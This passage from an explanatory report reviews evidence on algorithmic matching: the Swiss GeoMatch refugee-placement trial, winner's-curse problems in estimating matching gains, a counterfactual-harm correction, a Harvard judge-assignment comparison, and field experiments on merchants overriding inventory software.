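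The evidence that GeoMatch works better in normal times is suggestive but not conclusive. The plan included a warning that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but it didn't specify the comparison between earlier and later cohorts. The difference between them was statistically significant with adjustment for the refugees' characteristics (p = 0.039) but not without it (p = 0.070). The effect on employment at 36 months was also about the same for the later cohorts (5.5 points) as for all cohorts (5.2), which implies that the earlier cohorts gained too by their third year.

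Even a small effect could justify the software, because it costs little to run. Bansak and colleagues value a month of employment at 1,950 Swiss francs to the government, counting lower support payments and higher contributions and taxes. They assume running costs of 50 francs per adult and estimate a net benefit of about 1,300 francs. That figure excludes development costs and relies on an estimated effect of 1.95 points, whose interval includes zero.

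A higher average also doesn't mean that every refugee gained. GeoMatch may have given someone a worse canton than the lottery would have, because another person needed the better one more. In the 2022–2023 cohorts, 34.4 percent of treated cases had no employment in three years, compared with 39.0 percent of control cases. But comparing the groups can't identify who would have done better under the lottery.

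### What the officers contributed

The officers followed 96.5 percent of the recommendations in the treatment group and 97.3 percent in the control group. Because they could override recommendations in both groups, the trial measures the value of GeoMatch's recommendations over random ones, but not whether the power to override helped or whether GeoMatch would have done better without the officers.

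The Swiss trial compares GeoMatch with a lottery within quotas, not with expert placement. Officers in some American agencies have chosen locations after considering each family's circumstances. GeoMatch could beat the lottery and still do worse than an experienced officer with time to study each case.

Officers overrode about 35 recommendations in the treatment group and 27 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. If they had been able to recognise cantons with poor job prospects, they should have rejected more of the random recommendations. Their written explanations instead mentioned family ties, rules on family reunification and medical needs. Such overrides may have helped those families a great deal, but the trial's employment data would not capture most of that benefit.

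Officers had also used their judgment before the software made any recommendation, by screening each case. Only "free" cases, which the Secretariat could place in any canton, entered the trial. These made up about a third of adult placements in the fast-track asylum procedure. The others had constraints such as medical needs or close relatives in a particular canton. The 3 percent override rate therefore excludes the most obvious exceptions, and an agency that skipped the screening would probably have a higher rate.

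The officers did not know which recommendations came from the algorithm, which also limits what the trial can show about everyday use. An officer who knows that a recommendation comes from an algorithm may trust it too much or reject it too readily. The trial had to exclude these reactions to isolate the effect of better recommendations, but an agency that announces its new software will have to deal with them.

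### The cost of separate quotas

Splitting the quotas made the comparison fair, but it also left GeoMatch with fewer possible matches. Suppose one family would do better in canton X and another in canton Y, and each canton has one place. With both families and both places available, GeoMatch can send each family to its better canton. If the trial puts only the first family and the place in Y in the treatment group, GeoMatch can only send that family to Y.

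The treatment group had about 1,000 cases, so GeoMatch usually had several options. But the quotas give Uri, a small canton, only four of every 1,000 cases. The software also had to balance nationalities and place cases as they arrived instead of all at once. If the Secretariat used GeoMatch for every free case, the pool would be twice as large and the software could find matches that weren't possible in the trial.

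Bansak and colleagues therefore call the trial a conservative test. They also point to the sparse data in the Swiss register and to the nationality quotas, which prevented GeoMatch from sending more people to cantons where they already spoke the language. These are good reasons to expect larger gains from a less restricted system, but the trial doesn't show how much larger.

### Predicted gains and real ones

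Before this trial, every published estimate of the benefits of refugee matching came from past data. Researchers typically used a model to choose new placements and then used the same model to estimate how well those placements would work, as in the HIAS backtests described earlier.

Lee and colleagues argue that predicted scores of this kind can't show that a matching beats past human decisions. Suppose officers sent families to town M only if they had relatives there, and 70 percent of those families found work. The model has no data on relatives, so it predicts 70 percent for everyone in M. A family without relatives in M has a true chance of 30 percent there and 50 percent in N, so an officer would choose N. Following the model would place the family in M for a predicted gain of 20 percentage points, but the family's true chance would fall by 20 points.

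Checking the model's accuracy on past cases wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all the families in M had relatives there. The predictions become wrong only when the software starts sending different families there.

Prediction errors can produce false gains even when officers have no private knowledge. Suppose every refugee has a 30 percent chance of finding work everywhere, but the model randomly predicts 35 percent for half of the possible placements and 25 percent for the rest. A matching that favours high scores will consist mostly of placements with predictions of 35 percent. Predicted employment will then be nearly 35 percent, but the true figure will still be 30. The options that look best tend to be the most overestimated, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

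In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugee placement so that no matching could beat random assignment. Using the standard evaluation method, they still estimated gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent estimated in published studies. A common safeguard is to train a second model on separate data for the evaluation, but they show that this can also fail because the second model may share the first one's systematic errors.

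The simulation shows that the method can produce large estimated gains where none exist, but it doesn't show that the published gains were false. Researchers can check those gains with inverse probability weighting. They look only at refugees whom the agency happened to send to the place the algorithm would have chosen, and see whether those refugees found work. They weight each person to stand in for similar people who went elsewhere, so someone in a town that received 5 percent of refugees counts 20 times. This approach doesn't need predicted outcomes, but its results can depend on a small number of people with large weights.

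Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded to this criticism in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by applying the method to refugees that Global Refuge placed in the United States. They also used a combined method, which corrects the model's predictions using the real outcomes of the people whose placements matched. The table gives the estimated employment gains in percentage points.

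| Data | Model's own estimate | Weighting alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original 2018 study | +13.2 | +14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | +9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| All placements in 2016 | +8.4 | +4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | +8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

The estimates are broadly similar to the model's own, and most of the other versions gave intervals above zero. This is some evidence against a large winner's curse, but the intervals are wide enough to include both no gain and a gain much larger than the model predicted. The calculation also assumes that one refugee's placement doesn't affect another's outcome. The refugees in the sample looked for work alongside people the agency had placed in its usual way, and the algorithm would have given them different neighbours and competitors.

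The Swiss trial provides stronger evidence because it compares real outcomes. An earlier Swiss backtest predicted that matching would raise third-year employment by 11 points, from 15 to 26 percent. The closest result from the trial, employment of individual adults at 36 months, was a gain of 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. Much of the gap may come from the trial's stricter rules, since the backtest had no nationality quotas and could rearrange a whole year's arrivals at once.

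The model's predictions for the placements made in the trial were closer. For the 2022–2023 cohorts, it predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.9. It also predicted a gain for the 2020 and 2021 cohorts, but the trial found no clear effect on their months in work. The Secretariat couldn't have known from the predictions alone which years to trust.

### Avoiding harm to past successes

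Lee and colleagues also propose a way to correct the predictions. They say an algorithm causes counterfactual harm to a group of refugees if fewer of them would have found work under its matching than actually did under the agency's decisions.

For a past group, one kind of matching is certain not to reduce the number of people employed. Everyone who found work stays where they were, and the algorithm can rearrange only the people who didn't, because they have no jobs to lose.

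The next step is to change the predictions as little as possible so that the solver chooses such a matching by itself. Let $p_r$ again be a location's shadow price and $y_i$ the best adjusted score that a person can get anywhere. For each placement in the harmless matching, the corrected prediction is

$$\tilde u_{ir}=y_i+p_r+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. After subtracting the price, the person's score there is $y_i+\epsilon$, just above the best alternative, so the solver chooses it. The other predictions don't change.

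For example, suppose two towns have one place each. Refugee J found work in the first town, and refugee K didn't find work in the second. The model had predicted 0.4 for J in the first town and 0.6 in the second, and 0.7 for K in the first and 0.5 in the second. It would swap them, because that raises the predicted total from 0.9 to 1.3. The correction raises J's score in the first town to just over 0.6 and K's in the second to just over 0.7. The original placements now have a higher total than the swap, so J stays in the first town and keeps the job.

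An agency can make this correction only after it knows who found work. For new arrivals, Lee and colleagues train a neural network on many past groups to predict the corrected scores, but using predictions removes the guarantee that the matching will be harmless.

They tested it on synthetic groups of 100 refugees and ten locations. The model's predictions were 60 percent too high at half the locations and 60 percent too low at the others. They represented past decisions by shuffling some of the placements in the best possible matching. The table shows the percentage of groups that each method harmed.

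| Past placements shuffled | True probabilities | Model's predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| 25% | 23.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| 50% | 13.6 | 41.0 | 33.9 |
| 75% | 9.2 | 24.8 | 22.9 |
| All | 6.0 | 15.6 | 16.0 |

The correction helped when past decisions were fairly good but made no real difference when they were random. Switzerland's usual procedure is closest to the random case, so the correction would probably have added little there. It might be more useful to an agency whose officers place people well.

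Even a matching based on the true probabilities harmed almost a quarter of the groups when past decisions were nearly optimal. Luck partly determines who finds work, so the matching with better prospects sometimes produces fewer jobs. For the same reason, the correction can't distinguish an officer's good judgment from luck. If someone with a 10 percent chance happened to find a job, the correction preserves that placement and trains the network to imitate it.

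Lee and colleagues couldn't get real refugee data, and the model's errors in their simulation were very large. They also assume the algorithm replaces the officer, so they don't test whether an officer who could override it would prevent the same harm.

### Judges for a startup competition

A competition at Harvard University provided a more direct comparison of people and an algorithm. The President's Innovation Challenge awards more than $500,000 a year to startups founded by students and alumni. Its organisers have to match each startup with judges who have the right expertise, without overloading any judge. In 2025, each startup needed 12 judges, and the algorithm could assign each judge at most seven startups.

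*Who is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that compares judges' profiles with startups' applications and estimates how well they fit. A solver then assigns the judges, giving priority to the startup whose judges fit it worst. Competition staff and researchers had rated 105 possible pairs to train the system.

For the smallest part of the competition, with 19 startups and 66 judges, staff and the algorithm each made a complete set of assignments independently. The judges then reviewed startups from both sets without knowing whether staff or the algorithm had assigned them, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one matched their expertise.

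This design avoided competition for judges while keeping all 66 available to both methods, because a judge could review one startup for the staff's set and another for the algorithm's. This wouldn't work for refugee placement, since a family can't live in two cantons.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings received | 197 | 194 |
| Average rating | 3.94 | 3.90 |
| Data collection | Included below | 1–2 hours |
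| Assignment | 8–12 hours | 1–2 minutes |

The difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Both averages include the same 82 ratings of pairs that staff and the algorithm both chose, which makes the methods look more alike. Without those ratings, the averages are about 3.83 for staff and 3.75 for the algorithm. If the ratings are independent, the margin of error on this difference is roughly a quarter of a point. The algorithm could be slightly better or noticeably worse than staff, but a large difference is unlikely.

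The time saving is clearer. In earlier years, staff spent about a week on the whole competition. In 2025, collecting data and running the algorithm for all the startups would have taken five to seven hours without any manual changes. This doesn't include the time to develop the algorithm, which the organisers can reuse.

The pairs that both methods chose had an average rating of 4.10, higher than the pairs that only one chose. Agreement may therefore be a sign of a good match, and staff could concentrate on the assignments where they and the algorithm disagree. But to find those disagreements, staff would first have to make their own assignments, which would use up most of the time saved.

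In the other two parts of the competition, staff spent four to five hours changing the algorithm's assignments before sending them to the judges. This is the closest the study came to human final say, but Xi and colleagues didn't compare the assignments before and after the changes. The ratings also measure whether judges felt qualified, which may not be the same as whether they picked the best startups.

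### Managers who override stock decisions

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports a more direct test of overrides at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule a software tool's decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. The overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where merchants may have known about changes that the past data didn't show.

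*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a later experiment at a spare parts chain, where merchants could change the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm. Profitability rose by 4.92 percent on average compared with full automation. The contrast with the earlier experiment fits the argument for letting officers correct Annie's forecast instead of overriding its placements one by one. But other differences between the experiments could explain the results.

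Neither result settles the question for limited places. Both are changes in profitability, which don't show what one product loses when a merchant's decision uses stock or space that another product needs. An officer also usually can't add an opening in a town the way a store can often order more of a part.

The CoMatch experiment measured what people add when places are limited, but its patients were fictional and participants could see the patients' true chances. To test this with real placements, an agency could use the same software for two groups of cases, give each group separate but identical quotas, and let officers override the software in only one group. Anyone displaced by an override would then be in the same group as the person who benefited, so the group's average would include both effects. Officers would still need to make exceptions for medical needs and legal rights in both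 groups.

Such a trial would have to be very large if overrides were as rare as in Switzerland. Suppose officers overrode 3 percent of recommendations and each override raised total employment by as much as a gain of 20 percentage points for one case. Average employment would rise by only 0.6 points, well within the GeoMatch trial's margin of error of about 2.1 points. Reducing that margin to 0.6 points would take about 25,000 cases, or more than 40 years at the rate of the Swiss trial.

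A study would need far fewer cases if it included only those where an officer wants to override the algorithm. The officer would record the canton they prefer and their reason, and a computer would decide at random whether the override went ahead. Researchers could then compare how people fared with and without the override, but they would also have to follow anyone else who gained or lost a place as a result.
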